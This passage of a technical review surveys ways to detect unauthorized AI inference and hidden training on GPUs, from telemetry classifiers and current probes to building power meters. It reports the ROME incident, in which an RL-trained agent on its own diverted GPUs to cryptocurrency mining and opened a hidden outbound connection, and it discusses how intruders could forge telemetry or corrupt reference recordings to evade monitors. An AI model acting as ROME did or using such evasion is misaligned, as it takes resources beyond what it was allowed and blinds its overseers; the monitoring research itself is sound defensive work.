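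The results probably overstate somewhat how well the detection works. A hundred of the 123 samples belonged to a single malware family. The classifier that picks out suspicious machines was tested on later minutes of the same recordings it was trained on, not on new malware. Even so, its best version wrongly flagged about 2.4% of the recordings from clean machines, which would mean a lot of false alarms for a cloud company with thousands of machines.

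MagTracer still detected at least 81% of the mining samples when the miner was throttled by pausing it for up to about three-quarters of the time. Xiao and colleagues argue that mining more slowly than this would be unprofitable and do less harm, since it takes fewer resources from the victim.

Neither half of that argument works well for unauthorized inference. A miner's income depends on how many hashes it computes, but someone who steals inference may not aim to earn money from each token. The harm depends more on what the model writes than on how much electricity it uses. A few thousand tokens might be enough to plan a break-in, and a slow model can produce them. Throttling does hamper AI workloads, but lost mining income is not a guide to how much.

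### Network traffic and the ROME incident

Defenders can also find miners through the mining pools they connect to. *CryptoCatch* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) looks for mining in encrypted network traffic, where the timing and size of messages are visible but their contents are not. A classifier first picks out connections that resemble mining. The system then contacts the suspicious address, posing as a miner. A reply in a mining protocol shows that the address belongs to a pool.

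The classifier scored 0.99 on F1, a measure that falls when a detector misses cases or raises false alarms. Shi and colleagues say that contacting the suspected pools reduced false positives to below 5%, from an industry average of around 30%. Their mining traffic covered seven cryptocurrencies, but their innocent traffic came from a 2017 dataset based on the behaviour of 25 users, so it is unclear how well the classifier would do with present-day traffic, which includes many automated requests to AI services.

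Network traffic also exposed the best-known case of an AI agent that mined cryptocurrency without permission. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba trained ROME, an agent that writes and runs code. The training included reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like mining and attempts to reach internal parts of the network.

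The researchers first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder. When the violations recurred in several runs, the researchers compared the times of the firewall alerts with system telemetry and the training records. The traffic matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started it. The agent had diverted GPU capacity to mining and, in one case, opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. Its task prompts contained no instruction to do either.

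The firewall exposed the incident, and telemetry later helped to find the cause. The published account doesn't give the number of episodes or the amount of computing involved, so it is hard to judge whether power or GPU readings alone could have revealed the mining. Detecting it that way would have been difficult, because GPUs in a training cluster are expected to be busy.

If ROME had used the same GPUs to run a second language model instead of mining, it would not have contacted a mining pool or produced mining traffic. The firewall might still have caught the hidden connection and the attempts to explore the network, because these come from what an agent does with its computer access. A model that only answered prompts on the same machine would produce neither.

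### How far the methods carry over to inference

Inference is harder to detect than mining. It comes in bursts, and its pattern of resource use varies with the model, the length of the text and the number of users. A miner's pattern depends on a public algorithm that it must follow exactly, but an intruder running inference can choose from many different models.

Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026) compared mining with inference in *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*. They ran six workloads on an NVIDIA L40S, a data-centre GPU, and recorded 20 kinds of telemetry ten times a second. They found that the workloads formed separate groups. The miner, for example, drew a steady 87 W while the reported utilization of the GPU's computing units was 0%.

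This is weak evidence that telemetry can tell the two apart. The "inference" was a tiny two-layer network with regular pauses, and the "miner" was a stand-in that used the same matrix multiplication as the simulated training. Benda and colleagues also report no error rates. The signature they attribute to the miner may not come from mining. Merely opening a session on a GPU raises its clock speed and power draw, by about 50 W in Vadari's H100 tests. Benda and colleagues' miner drew 43 W more than the idle GPU, with high clock speeds and no reported activity, which looks very much like an open session with nothing running.

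For the four main methods, the closest work on AI workloads is as follows.

| Method | What it recognises in mining | Closest work on AI workloads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance counters | One algorithm repeated without change | WAVE, which identifies inference from GPU counters |
| Magnetic sensor | Pulses at a predictable rate | A current probe on a GPU's power supply |
| Memory scan from the hypervisor | Known programs and fixed constants | No inference category in Google Cloud's service |
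| Processor telemetry in security software | Repeated arithmetic on the CPU | No inference detector in Intel's or Microsoft's descriptions |

Performance counters have the most direct equivalent in inference detection. Rahman and Tajdari cite WAVE, a 2026 system by Xu and colleagues that identified inference workloads with 87 to 93% accuracy. However, its measurements added 1,200 to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-minute task would take 13 to 54 minutes. Gangwal and colleagues chose CPU counters for detecting mining partly because reading them slows a computer very little. WAVE shows that inference leaves a pattern in GPU counters, but its measurements slow a machine too much to run all the time. Classifiers that use lighter GPU telemetry are more practical.

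None of these studies uses a direct equivalent of the magnetic method, but one uses a related method that measures the current itself. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a probe on the power supply of one GPU and recorded the current while it ran 17 open-weight models and 25 non-AI workloads.

MagTracer's results don't show how its sensor would respond to a language model, because its 80 ordinary tasks included deep learning training but had no category for inference. Decode produces a roughly regular pattern, since the model runs through its layers again for each token. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model described earlier has 64 layers and generated 25.6 tokens per second, so it ran about 1,640 layers per second. That rate falls within MagTracer's expected mining range for 8 of the 14 GPUs. None of those cards has enough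 memory for that model, and a smaller one would have its own rate, but the example suggests that decode could in principle set off a mining alarm. It may also be possible to train a similar sensor to recognise decode, though the peak would probably be less clean than a miner's because the layers are not all alike and generation slows as the text grows.

Memory scanning looks like the easiest method to adapt. The popular inference programs and open-weight models are public, so a cloud company could collect their fingerprints in advance, as Google has done for mining software. These fingerprints would be less durable than those of miners, because changing a mining constant breaks the miner, while people often alter the weights of open models and the models still work. Google's existing scans might also miss the weights. Its documentation does not mention GPU memory, where the weights usually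 sit while a model runs, and its separate disk scan examines executable files, while weights are normally stored as data.

Processor telemetry in its present form would probably help least, since it covers only the CPU. It might be better at detecting a small model that runs on a laptop's CPU, but Intel and Microsoft would first need to train a detector for that workload. The detector would also have to ignore the local AI features that more and more ordinary programs include.

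Part of the network method also applies to detecting inference. Many inference servers will send a list of their models to anyone who requests it, so an organisation could query the machines on its own network and compare the responses with a list of approved servers. This would miss a model run by a program that accepts no network connections.

The biggest advantage of cryptojacking detectors may be that hardly anyone wants a miner on an office PC or a company's web server, so recognising one is nearly enough to show that it is unauthorized. None of the accuracy figures measure this advantage. Finding a language model on the same machine is much weaker evidence of unauthorized use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a different approach, in which a check is trained only on the work that the operator has declared and flags anything else. This removes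 the need for an example of every model that an intruder might bring, but somebody has to say in advance what the machine is for.

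## Recognising workloads from a GPU's own counters

Checking a machine against the work its owner has declared requires measuring what the machine is doing. On NVIDIA hardware, the easiest way is to read the GPU's telemetry through NVML, which needs no special privileges and doesn't noticeably slow the GPU. Rahman and Tajdari used these readings to build a classifier that is correct about 98% of the time, but it only detects whether a GPU is training a model. There is much less evidence on recognising inference from the same readings.

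### What NVML measures

Rahman and Tajdari record nine readings once a second.

| Reading | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| GPU utilization | Share of recent time in which any program was running on the GPU |
| Memory utilization | Share of recent time in which programs were reading or writing GPU memory |
| Memory used | How much GPU memory programs have reserved |
| Power draw | Electrical power, in watts |
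| Temperature | Heat of the chip |
| Core clock | Speed of the computing units |
| Memory clock | Speed of the memory |
| PCIe sent and PCIe received (two readings) | Data moving between the GPU and the rest of the machine |

The two utilization readings measure the share of time the GPU is active, so they can reach 100% while much of the chip sits idle. In tests on an L40S by Benda and colleagues, a program that accessed the GPU's memory heavily and a simulated training run both showed about 100% utilization, but the first drew 237 W and the second 349 W. Memory speed also limits decode, so a model generating text for a few users should show high utilization and moderate power draw. That fits the 147 to 292 W that Ma and colleagues measured on a 700 W chip.

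These readings cover the whole GPU, whoever is using it. Benda and colleagues found this by accident when they recorded a supposedly idle GPU on a shared cluster and saw 99% utilization from other people's jobs. An owner could also notice unauthorized inference without a classifier if a GPU that should be idle is busy. This is probably the most dependable way to use NVML for detecting it, but it works only on machines with predictable idle hours and doesn't reveal what the GPU is doing.

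NVML's power readings are only approximate. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), NVIDIA gives an accuracy of ±5% for power readings on Fermi and Kepler, two chip generations from the early 2010s, but none for the energy counter on the A100's chip. Rahman and Tajdari compared NVML with a smart plug on a desktop computer with an RTX 5080. Over 13 undisguised workloads, power at the wall rose by 0.97 W for every extra watt that NVML reported, so the readings follow real changes well. Readings for individual seconds were typically off by 38 W, presumably in part because the plug also measures the processor, fans and everything else in the computer. These results assume that nobody has tampered with the readings. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that an intruder with full control of the host can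 forge them.

### From nine readings to one verdict

Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop card with 6 GB of memory to the B200, a data-centre GPU with 192 GB. The recordings total about 117 GPU-hours, but the running time was about 65 hours because some runs used several GPUs at once. The average run lasted just under three minutes.

| Type of workload | Runs | Examples |
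| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 867 | Image classifiers, language models of up to 70 billion parameters; 421 runs were disguised as other work |
| Inference | 352 | 264 runs of language models, plus image classification, speech recognition and image generation |
| Other | 185 | 65 scientific computing, 36 cryptocurrency mining, 36 rendering or video processing, 34 idle, 14 miscellaneous |

A single reading reveals little, so the classifier works on windows of 30 seconds, with a new window starting every 15 seconds. It reduces each window to 166 numbers, called features:

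9 readings × 13 statistics = 117

3 readings × 5 time lags = 15

other features = 34

The 13 statistics include the mean, the spread and several percentiles. The time lags detect repetition by comparing utilization, power and memory use with their own values 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds earlier. The remaining features include the ratio of power to utilization, the rate at which memory use climbs and the time it takes to level off. Some of these target training, such as a test for regular cycles in power draw caused by the program's repeated passes over its data. A few target inference, such as how often the GPU switches between busy and idle, since a GPU running inference can sit idle between requests.

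A random forest of 400 decision trees uses the features to estimate the probability that the GPU is training a model. Rahman and Tajdari also tried logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up the features with a fixed weight for each. The forest reached 98.2% accuracy and logistic regression reached 89.8%, so much of the useful information lies in combinations of features.

The runs were divided into five groups. The classifier was trained on four and tested on the fifth, and this was repeated until each group had served as the test set once. All windows from one run stayed in the same group, because otherwise the classifier could have scored well by recognising runs it had seen in training.

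### What the 98% measures

The classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the training windows and mislabelled 3.06% of the others as training. Shorter windows barely reduced accuracy, which was still 98.15% with only five seconds of readings.

Rahman and Tajdari present these figures as their result before any disguise, but the figures cover 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so they appear to include most or all of the disguised ones. On undisguised work alone, the classifier was 100% accurate on new runs when its training data included the same GPU models. Its accuracy averaged 97.6% when it was tested on an undisguised workload left out of its training data. The 97.6% figure is more relevant to detecting an intruder, because an intruder can bring a program that the defender has never recorded.

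These percentages measure how well the classifier separates training from "not training", which includes inference. A classifier could score 100% without being able to tell a stolen chatbot from an idle GPU or a film render, so the percentages don't measure how well it finds hidden inference.

Inference matters to this classifier mainly as a source of false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100, nearly all of them ordinary inference, and measured how many operations each performed per byte fetched from memory. The ratio fell within the training range in 101 of them. Prefill at 32 bits per number had almost the same ratio as training, while decode had a much lower one. A hidden model that processes long prompts all day might therefore set off a false training alarm, though the classifier's other features are meant to prevent this.

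The short recordings also leave out a likely pattern of hidden use, in which someone loads a model and sends it a few prompts an hour. Most 30-second windows would then contain no inference, only an open session and some occupied memory. In Vadari's experiments, that combination drew the same power whether or not the memory held a model.

### GPU models that the classifier has not seen

A defender will often want to watch a GPU model that nobody has recorded training data for. Rahman and Tajdari tested this case by training the classifier on eight GPU models and testing it on a ninth, once for each of the nine models. The classifier's accuracy was 100% on eight models and at least 99.4% on the B200.

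This is better than the classifier did on familiar hardware. When it learned from one GPU model and was tested on other runs from the same GPU model, accuracy ranged from 95.1 to 100%. The test on unfamiliar hardware probably included few new programs, because the other eight GPUs had already run most of them. If someone ran a stolen model on an unfamiliar card, both the program and the hardware could be new to the classifier.

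Classifiers trained on data from a single GPU model transfer less well to other models. Accuracy was consistently above 90% between data-centre GPUs, but a classifier trained on one consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs, worse than a coin toss. One probable reason is that the same reading can indicate different workloads on different cards. An idle H100 with an open session draws about 121 W, close to the average draw of a consumer card running a 7-billion-parameter model.

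Rahman and Tajdari consider this weakness irrelevant to governance, because a regulator can collect data from many GPU models before deploying a classifier. The same seems true for a large security company. The argument is weaker for a small firm that records normal activity on its own gaming PCs and hopes to use the result on a rented server. Gangwal and colleagues had a similar problem detecting cryptocurrency mining, where a profile from one processor was useless on another.

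### Inference among other demanding work

An owner who finds a GPU unexpectedly busy wants to know whether it is running a language model, a game, a render or a simulation. The version of the classifier that Rahman and Tajdari recommend for actual use has two random forests. The first decides whether the workload is machine learning of any kind, relying mostly on absolute levels such as peak memory use and power. If it is, the second decides whether it is training or inference. The second forest gets only patterns over time, not absolute levels, so that it doesn't memorise how much power particular models use on particular cards.

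On a machine that should run no AI at all, the first forest alone could detect unauthorized inference. Rahman and Tajdari give no separate score for it, and their data would support only a rough one, because apart from the idle and mining runs, just 115 recordings represent everything else people do with a GPU. The listed examples don't include video games, which are one of the most common reasons for a home GPU to be busy.

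Other work suggests that power draw alone would not be enough for this. Jain, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Minos*, grouped scientific, graph-analysis and AI workloads by their power draw on an MI300X, a data-centre GPU made by AMD. They measured power every one to two milliseconds, kept the samples at or above half of the chip's rated power and sorted them into bands:

share of a band = samples in the band ÷ all samples kept

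They then grouped workloads with similar shares. Inference with Llama language models and with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, fell into the same group as three scientific programs that simulate molecules, fluids and the properties of materials. At some batch sizes (the number of requests the model handles at once), Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters moved to a different group that included PageRank, an algorithm that ranks linked web pages.

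Jain and colleagues designed their method to predict how programs respond when an operator limits the GPU's speed, not to identify software. It discards the order of the samples, which would have helped with identification. In their recordings, each round of Llama inference had about one second of prefill and then about two seconds of decode, while the materials program stayed near idle for long stretches and then produced a short burst. A person could tell the two traces apart at a glance. But at NVML's usual one reading per second, a three-second request yields only about three readings, so a classifier would have to rely on patterns over many requests.

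Decode's dependence on memory speed is another trait it shares with many ordinary workloads. In *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, Cankur and Kulkarni (2025) found that memory speed limited 81% of jobs on Perlmutter, an American supercomputer used for science. A detector looking for this trait there would flag most of the machine's normal work, and it could also miss some language models. When Jain and colleagues measured computing and memory activity on A100 GPUs, Llama 2 inference fell among the compute-intensive programs and Llama 3.1 in a mixed group, perhaps because prefill and larger batches outweighed decode.

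Benda and colleagues used NVML to record simulated inference and several other workloads. Utilization was 0% for their small network, the idle GPU, the simulated miner and a simulated theft of model weights. They separated these four by clock speed and by the amount of data leaving the GPU. The data readings are hard to trust, because the simulated theft repeatedly copied a 1 GB block out of the GPU, yet NVML's reading was about 603 KB per second. At that rate a single copy would take 28 minutes, and the recording lasted five. Either the copying hardly ran or the counter missed nearly all of it.

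Gargiulo and Kulp made a much better comparison of language models with non-AI programs, but they used a probe on the GPU's power supply instead of these counters.

### Looking for a change

A defender could also look for any unusual activity instead of trying to recognise inference. This approach, called unsupervised anomaly detection, needs no recordings of the models an intruder might run.

*Seeing is believing* (Chen, Chien and colleagues, 2025) describes Unveil, a tool for cloud operators to find faults that slow a customer's AI job but don't stop it. Unveil takes about 400 readings from the host machine every tenth of a second, covering processors, GPUs, memory, disks and network. It summarises them in three-second windows, compares each window with all earlier ones using three methods, and flags the window if at least two methods find it unusual. Monitoring adds less than 2% overhead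 and requires no access to the customer's virtual machine.

Starting a language model on a machine that has been doing steady work should cause the kind of change that Unveil is designed to detect, because loading and running the model adds GPU activity. Chen and colleagues tested Unveil on poor settings and degraded conditions that affected jobs the customer wanted to run, not on a newly started model. Average detection times ranged from 35 seconds for reduced GPU power to 164 seconds for fragmented memory. Similar times for a language model would be fast enough to catch it long before an intruder had finished using it.

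Unveil uses its first five windows, about seven seconds of monitoring, as its initial baseline for normal activity. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss a fault that is present from the start and stays completely stable. It could also miss a model that was already running steadily when monitoring began. New legitimate jobs could cause false alarms because they also change the machine's activity, and on a busy machine they are far more common than unauthorized ones.

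Recording a healthy machine in advance doesn't necessarily solve this. Chen and colleagues trained an older detector, Prodigy, on one healthy run, and more than half of its scores on later healthy runs exceeded the alarm threshold. Prodigy might do much better with more data, but the result shows how much ordinary activity can vary even when the same job runs on the same hardware.

A test in *eACGM* (2025) is arguably closer to the case of an intruder's program sharing a GPU with the owner's. It ran several processes on shared GPUs and looked for the disturbance in readings such as utilization, memory and temperature. The best of seven methods reached only 65% accuracy, and a random forest, which works so well for recognising training, reached 64%. The test looked for competition between programs in general, so a detector designed around language models might do better. Still, the result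 is much less encouraging than the 98% above.

### Checking programs that the owner knows about

GPUs can also report much finer detail than NVML provides, such as how many instructions each kernel executed or how much data it loaded. A kernel is a small program that the GPU runs as one step of a larger program. Two projects use these counters to check software that the owner already knows about.

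*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checks whether a trusted GPU program has run as it should. It inserts a marker before and after each kernel and records the counters during normal runs. It then compares later runs with these recordings and raises an alarm after four mismatches in a row. The paper tests the method on four kinds of attack, including one that makes a neural network skip some of its layers and one that slows other programs by blocking their access to memory. For each kind, the average detection rate was between 95 and 100%, and the average false-positive rate was between 2 and 9%. The highest false-positive rate for a single program was 25%, because its kernels finished before the counters could take enough readings.

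ShadowScope would not directly reveal an intruder's model, because NVIDIA's profiling interface only covers kernels that run in the same session as the profiler, and an intruder's program would run in a separate one. It might still provide indirect evidence. Two of the four attacks came from outside the trusted program and still disturbed that program's memory readings, and a language model running beside it would also compete for memory. But Almusaddar and colleagues treat ordinary neighbouring programs as noise that their method should tolerate. When they ran other programs alongside a trusted neural network, its similarity to the baseline recordings fell from 0.98 to 0.90 at worst, which they still regard as a strong match.

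The other project is *Wave*, which Xu, Gong and colleagues (2026) presented at a computer architecture conference in March 2026. Rahman and Tajdari say it separates families of inference workloads with 87 to 93% accuracy. The team's public code, sept-usc's *Wave*, has a more specific purpose, which is to check whether a model is at least, or at most, as large as its operator claims. A customer who pays a cloud company for a large model could use it to check that the company hasn't substituted a smaller one.

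WAVE can check a model's claimed minimum size from GPU counters because the model's dimensions determine how much arithmetic its matrix multiplications require and how many bytes they load. The tool searches for a smaller model that would also fit the measurements, and rejects the claim if it finds one. The tests used GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models on three NVIDIA GPUs, with claimed sizes 25% below and above the real size.

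This is good evidence that detailed counters contain information about the size of a running model, but the check assumes that a language model is running, so it doesn't show that the counters can distinguish one from games and simulations. WAVE might be more useful for estimating the size of a model that an owner has already found. Its measurements slow the GPU too much for continuous use.

### Laptops, CPUs and other makers' chips

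Rahman and Tajdari tested only NVIDIA GPUs released since 2020. When they trained the classifier on each of the nine GPUs separately, its accuracy was lowest on the only laptop GPU, an RTX 4050, though still 95.1%. One laptop GPU is too few to generalise from, because manufacturers set different power limits for the same chip. In many laptops the GPU also shares its cooling with the processor, so a busy processor can change the GPU's readings.

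AMD, Huawei, Google and Amazon also make AI chips, and Rahman and Tajdari think that their approach could work with the equivalent readings. The experience of Jain and colleagues suggests that this would take some effort. AMD's standard power reading turned out to be so heavily averaged that short spikes disappeared, so they calculated power from a different counter:

power = change in energy used ÷ time between readings

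The result was too noisy to use directly, so they averaged neighbouring samples. They also avoided comparing utilization between AMD and NVIDIA GPUs because the two companies' tools measure it differently. A classifier trained on NVML readings would therefore need new training data for AMD hardware, and probably some new features.

Workloads are harder to recognise on Apple's M-series computers. The CPU and GPU share memory, so there is no equivalent of the two PCIe readings, and any program could cause an increase in memory use. People commonly run language models on these computers because the shared memory can hold larger models than most consumer graphics cards can.

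On a computer with no GPU, NVML provides no data, but small language models can still run on the CPU, more slowly. Developers can trace popular inference programs step by step on CPUs and phones, but they have to know which program to trace. The nearest tested method for finding an unknown workload is Gangwal and colleagues' use of CPU performance counters to detect cryptocurrency mining. It was published in 2019, before people commonly ran language models on laptops, and a chatbot's bursts of activity have little in common with a miner's steady repetition. Its near-perfect scores are therefore little guide to how well the same counters would recognise a language model.

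## Measuring from outside when the machine cannot be trusted

An intruder who controls the operating system can forge NVML readings, for example by replaying readings recorded during innocent work. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that a better classifier would not help, because its input would be false.

This objection assumes that the intruder fully controls the machine, which is plausible. Guan and colleagues' worm gained elevated access to most of the machines on its test network, though the experiment doesn't show whether an AI agent would fake telemetry in practice.

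The usual approach is to measure from somewhere the intruder cannot reach, or to have the hardware attest to its own integrity. Researchers and manufacturers have worked on five ways to do this.

| Source of the evidence | Who could install it | What the evidence covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on one GPU's power cables | Anyone who may open the machine | Mostly hidden training, on one GPU |
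| Power meter for a whole building | The building's owner, or an inspector with access | Hidden training, in simulation |
| Timed puzzles from another computer | Anyone who may run programs on the GPU | Delays while a language model shares the GPU |
| Attestation by the chip | The chip's maker builds it in and the owner turns it on | Altered firmware or settings |
| Separate processor on the network card | The server's owner or a cloud company | The maker's description of its features |

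### A probe on the GPU's power cables

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil around the auxiliary power cables of an NVIDIA H200. The coil picks up the magnetic field that a changing current produces. Like MagTracer's magnetic sensor, it does not rely on the machine's software.

Each recording lasted five seconds and took about 10 million samples a second, compared with the single reading a second that Rahman and Tajdari took from NVML. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 17 open-weight language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, doing inference and three kinds of training. They also recorded 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU, and repeated everything ten times:

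17 models × 4 tasks × 10 + 25 workloads × 10 = 930 recordings

They reduced each recording to 30 features. Most describe how the signal divides between slow and fast fluctuations, and the rest describe its rhythm, such as how often the GPU switches between active and quiet. None depends on the absolute size of the current, and the coil cannot measure a steady current anyway. The classifier has the same two stages as the version Rahman and Tajdari recommend. The first separates AI from other workloads, and the second separates training from inference.

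The classifier correctly labelled 97% of recordings as training, inference or non-AI work, even though its training data excluded the models in the test. Labelling everything "training" would have been right 55% of the time. The equipment could probably be much simpler, since accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 samples a second, which is below the sampling rate of a music CD.

These results show that language models and other GPU work can look different from outside the machine, but the tests covered only a narrow kind of inference. The models repeatedly processed batches of up to eight 512-token texts and never generated a token. They ran only prefill, whereas a chatbot spends most of its time in decode, generating tokens. The non-AI workloads were mostly single operations, such as sorting numbers or copying memory, rather than whole programs such as games. The 97% figure is therefore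 a poor guide to how well a probe would pick out a chatbot on a gaming PC.

A later study, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, partly fills this gap. Tom Kimpson trained the same kind of classifier on Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings and applied it to new recordings of a different model. It labelled 2.4% of prefill and none of the decode as training. It therefore raised few false alarms for training, but these figures don't show whether it recognized decode as inference or mistook it for non-AI work. On Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, Kimpson's classifier was 91% accurate, compared with 97% for theirs, perhaps because it used a lower sampling rate and fewer features.

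Gargiulo and Kulp designed the probe for an outside auditor, who would need physical access to the machine and probably a continuous presence on site. An owner looking for an intruder can get that access more easily, but would still need a probe for each GPU and a separate, trusted computer to collect the readings. A company that rents GPUs from a cloud provider would have to ask the provider to do all this.

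### Checking against the permitted work

Kimpson also used a current probe on an H200 to test a signature check, Scher and Thiergart's idea of recording the permitted work and flagging any departure from it. Kimpson found no earlier test of a signature check that used a sensor outside the chip.

The permitted work was prefill, decode and idle time for one 168-million-parameter language model, about 160 times smaller than the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current over several days, including training and other work for the tests. The software cut the signal into five-second windows and described each with 25 features, again without using the absolute size of the current.

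An isolation forest then scored each window. The forest had 500 decision trees, which divided the permitted recordings with random cuts until the windows were separate. An unusual window takes fewer cuts to separate than one that resembles the permitted work, so it gets a higher score. The method needs no examples of forbidden work because it measures only how unusual a window is.

The score needs a threshold, which Kimpson set using a separate set of permitted recordings:

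threshold = the score that 95% of these permitted windows do not exceed

There were 340 such windows, half from decoding and half from idle time, so about 17 scored above the threshold. To avoid alarms from isolated high scores, the monitor raised an alarm only when at least three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold. A new window started every second, and the alarm ended after five normal windows in a row.

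On the test day, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among ordinary inference. The recording cut four short. The monitor detected the other 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. The median excludes 47 episodes that started while an alarm was already on, presumably because of the previous episode.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but this is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate because the GPU was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. The monitor raised no false alarms during those 28 minutes of decode, but a test this short is compatible with a true rate of up to about six an hour. The test day included no permitted prefill.

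Kimpson also ran a classifier that had learned from examples of training on the same GPU. It caught all 188 episodes too, but raised three false alarms during the 28 minutes of decode. The difference is small enough to be partly luck. The stronger argument for the signature check is that it caught every episode without any examples of training.

The drawback is that the owner learns much less from an alarm. When the GPU ran undeclared non-AI programs, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. These alarms were correct, since the programs were undeclared, but the scores were about the same as those of hidden training. The owner would know that something unexpected was running but would have to find out what it was by other means.

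### Inference on a machine that declares none

The most useful test for unauthorized inference would be to build a reference from a machine's ordinary work, with no language model running, and then start a model. Kimpson did not run this test; every version of the reference included decode.

In the closest result, the reference left out prefill, and the check flagged every window of prefill, though only one run was available. With a reference made only from decode, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time. The method therefore clearly distinguishes idle time, prefill and decode, and a model that started up on an idle GPU would very likely set off an alarm. An ordinary power meter might also detect it.

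A GPU that already does varied work is a harder case. The owner would have to record every permitted program, and a new game or a software update could look like an intruder. Kimpson suggests that an agreement could solve this by requiring the operator to declare everything that runs, so that anything undeclared is a violation. A company could plausibly do that for a server with one job, but it is hard to imagine anyone doing it for a home computer.

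On a server that legitimately runs a language model, the reference recordings of permitted work include decode, so an intruder who uses the same model would not stand out. An intruder who brings a different model might, but Kimpson's reference recordings include only one model, which is too few to tell whether a second would look different enough.

The separation was also fairly narrow. Permitted windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while hidden training, open training and non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. A larger model that serves many users would have more varied permitted scores, so the two ranges might overlap more.

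### The reference recording can go wrong

A signature check depends on a complete and clean reference. If a permitted workload is missing from it, the monitor raises an alarm whenever that workload runs. Kimpson calls this a loud failure. The monitor is useless for a while, but the owner notices and can record the missing workload.

A silent failure is worse, and it can happen without anyone cheating. In one of Kimpson's tests, the recordings used to set the threshold included idle time, but those used to build the forest did not. Idle time therefore received high scores and pushed the threshold up from 0.63 to 0.79. The monitor missed all 188 episodes of training and raised no false alarms, so from the outside it seemed to be working perfectly.

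Training that runs during the reference recording has the same effect. The threshold is the 95th percentile of window scores, so if forbidden work makes up more than about 5% of the windows, the threshold can rise to that work's scores. Forbidden work in the recordings used to build the forest instead makes similar work look normal.

Kimpson was thinking of an operator who corrupts the reference on purpose. A private owner faces a more mundane problem, since someone may already have broken in. If the intruder's model is running while the owner records "normal" activity, the recording will include the model's activity as normal. Recording on a freshly installed machine would be safer.

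Recording over several days also helps. When Kimpson built references from about four minutes of a single run, they flagged 29% of decode from other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run. The full reference, which covered several sessions, flagged only 5 of 850 decode windows over five days, each the first window of its run.

The simplest way to expose a silent failure is to run something forbidden on purpose. The working monitor flagged every window of openly run training, while the one with the raised threshold flagged 0.17%. An owner who wants to detect language models could run one and check whether the monitor flags it. Passing is necessary but not sufficient, because one of Kimpson's corrupted monitors still flagged more than 99% of open training but missed a hidden run that looked more like the permitted work.

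### A meter for a whole building

Putting a probe on every GPU would be a lot of work in a data centre with thousands of them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) considers a single meter on the building's electricity supply instead. When many GPUs train one model together, they all compute and then all exchange gradients, repeating this cycle about once a second, so their combined power rises and falls at the same rate.

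This rhythm drifts as chips warm up or slow down, so a search for one fixed frequency soon loses it. Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar that follows a moving tone. They divided five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measured how strongly each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz stood out in each frame. They then looked for the path through the frames with the highest score:

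score = (total contrast along the path − penalty for changes in frequency) ÷ number of frames

Contrast is the logarithm of the ratio between a frequency's power and the median power in that frame. A real training rhythm gives a smooth path with high contrast. Random fluctuations can also have high contrast, but they jump between frequencies, which lowers their score. With 23 possible frequencies in each frame, there are 23 to the power of 36 paths, and the standard Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

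When the threshold was set to give false alarms on 1% of recordings without training, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs. A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so a 1% rate would mean about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined evidence from successive recordings, which kept false alarms to about 0.1% of simulated day-long observations. The combined test detected at least 87% of training runs within a day, even when operators varied their work to hide the rhythm.

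The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Rahman and Tajdari read NVML once a second, so the same search would probably work poorly on their recordings even if no one had tampered with the telemetry.

All these results come from simulated power readings. The training part of the simulation is based on published measurements of data centres, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and did not check it against real recordings.

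This method cannot find a stolen chatbot, however realistic the simulation is, because it looks for training and treats inference as benign. In the simulation, requests join and leave all the time, so inference has no steady rhythm and the detector does not flag it. Kimpson and colleagues warn that large batch jobs, or servers that only do prefill, may repeat synchronised steps and be mistaken for training.

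One hidden model would also draw too little power to detect at the level of a whole building. A GPU drawing 300 W accounts for 0.03% of the power used by a 1 MW building, while the simulated meter's noise was about 0.5% of its average reading. Detection would be much easier with a meter on a single computer, but nobody has tested a meter like Rahman and Tajdari's smart plug for detecting hidden models.

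### What a power reading can rule out

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham considered an inspector who trusts the meter and knows what work a machine was supposed to do. They asked how much extra work the machine could have run without the energy total looking wrong.

The answer depends on how much energy each operation takes, and this varies a great deal. In tests of matrix multiplication on an A100, the cost ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule. Most of the difference came from the number format, but the values of the numbers mattered as well. The researchers express the largest hidden workload as a share of the machine's full capacity:

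largest hidden share = the smaller of E and (1 − h) × γ

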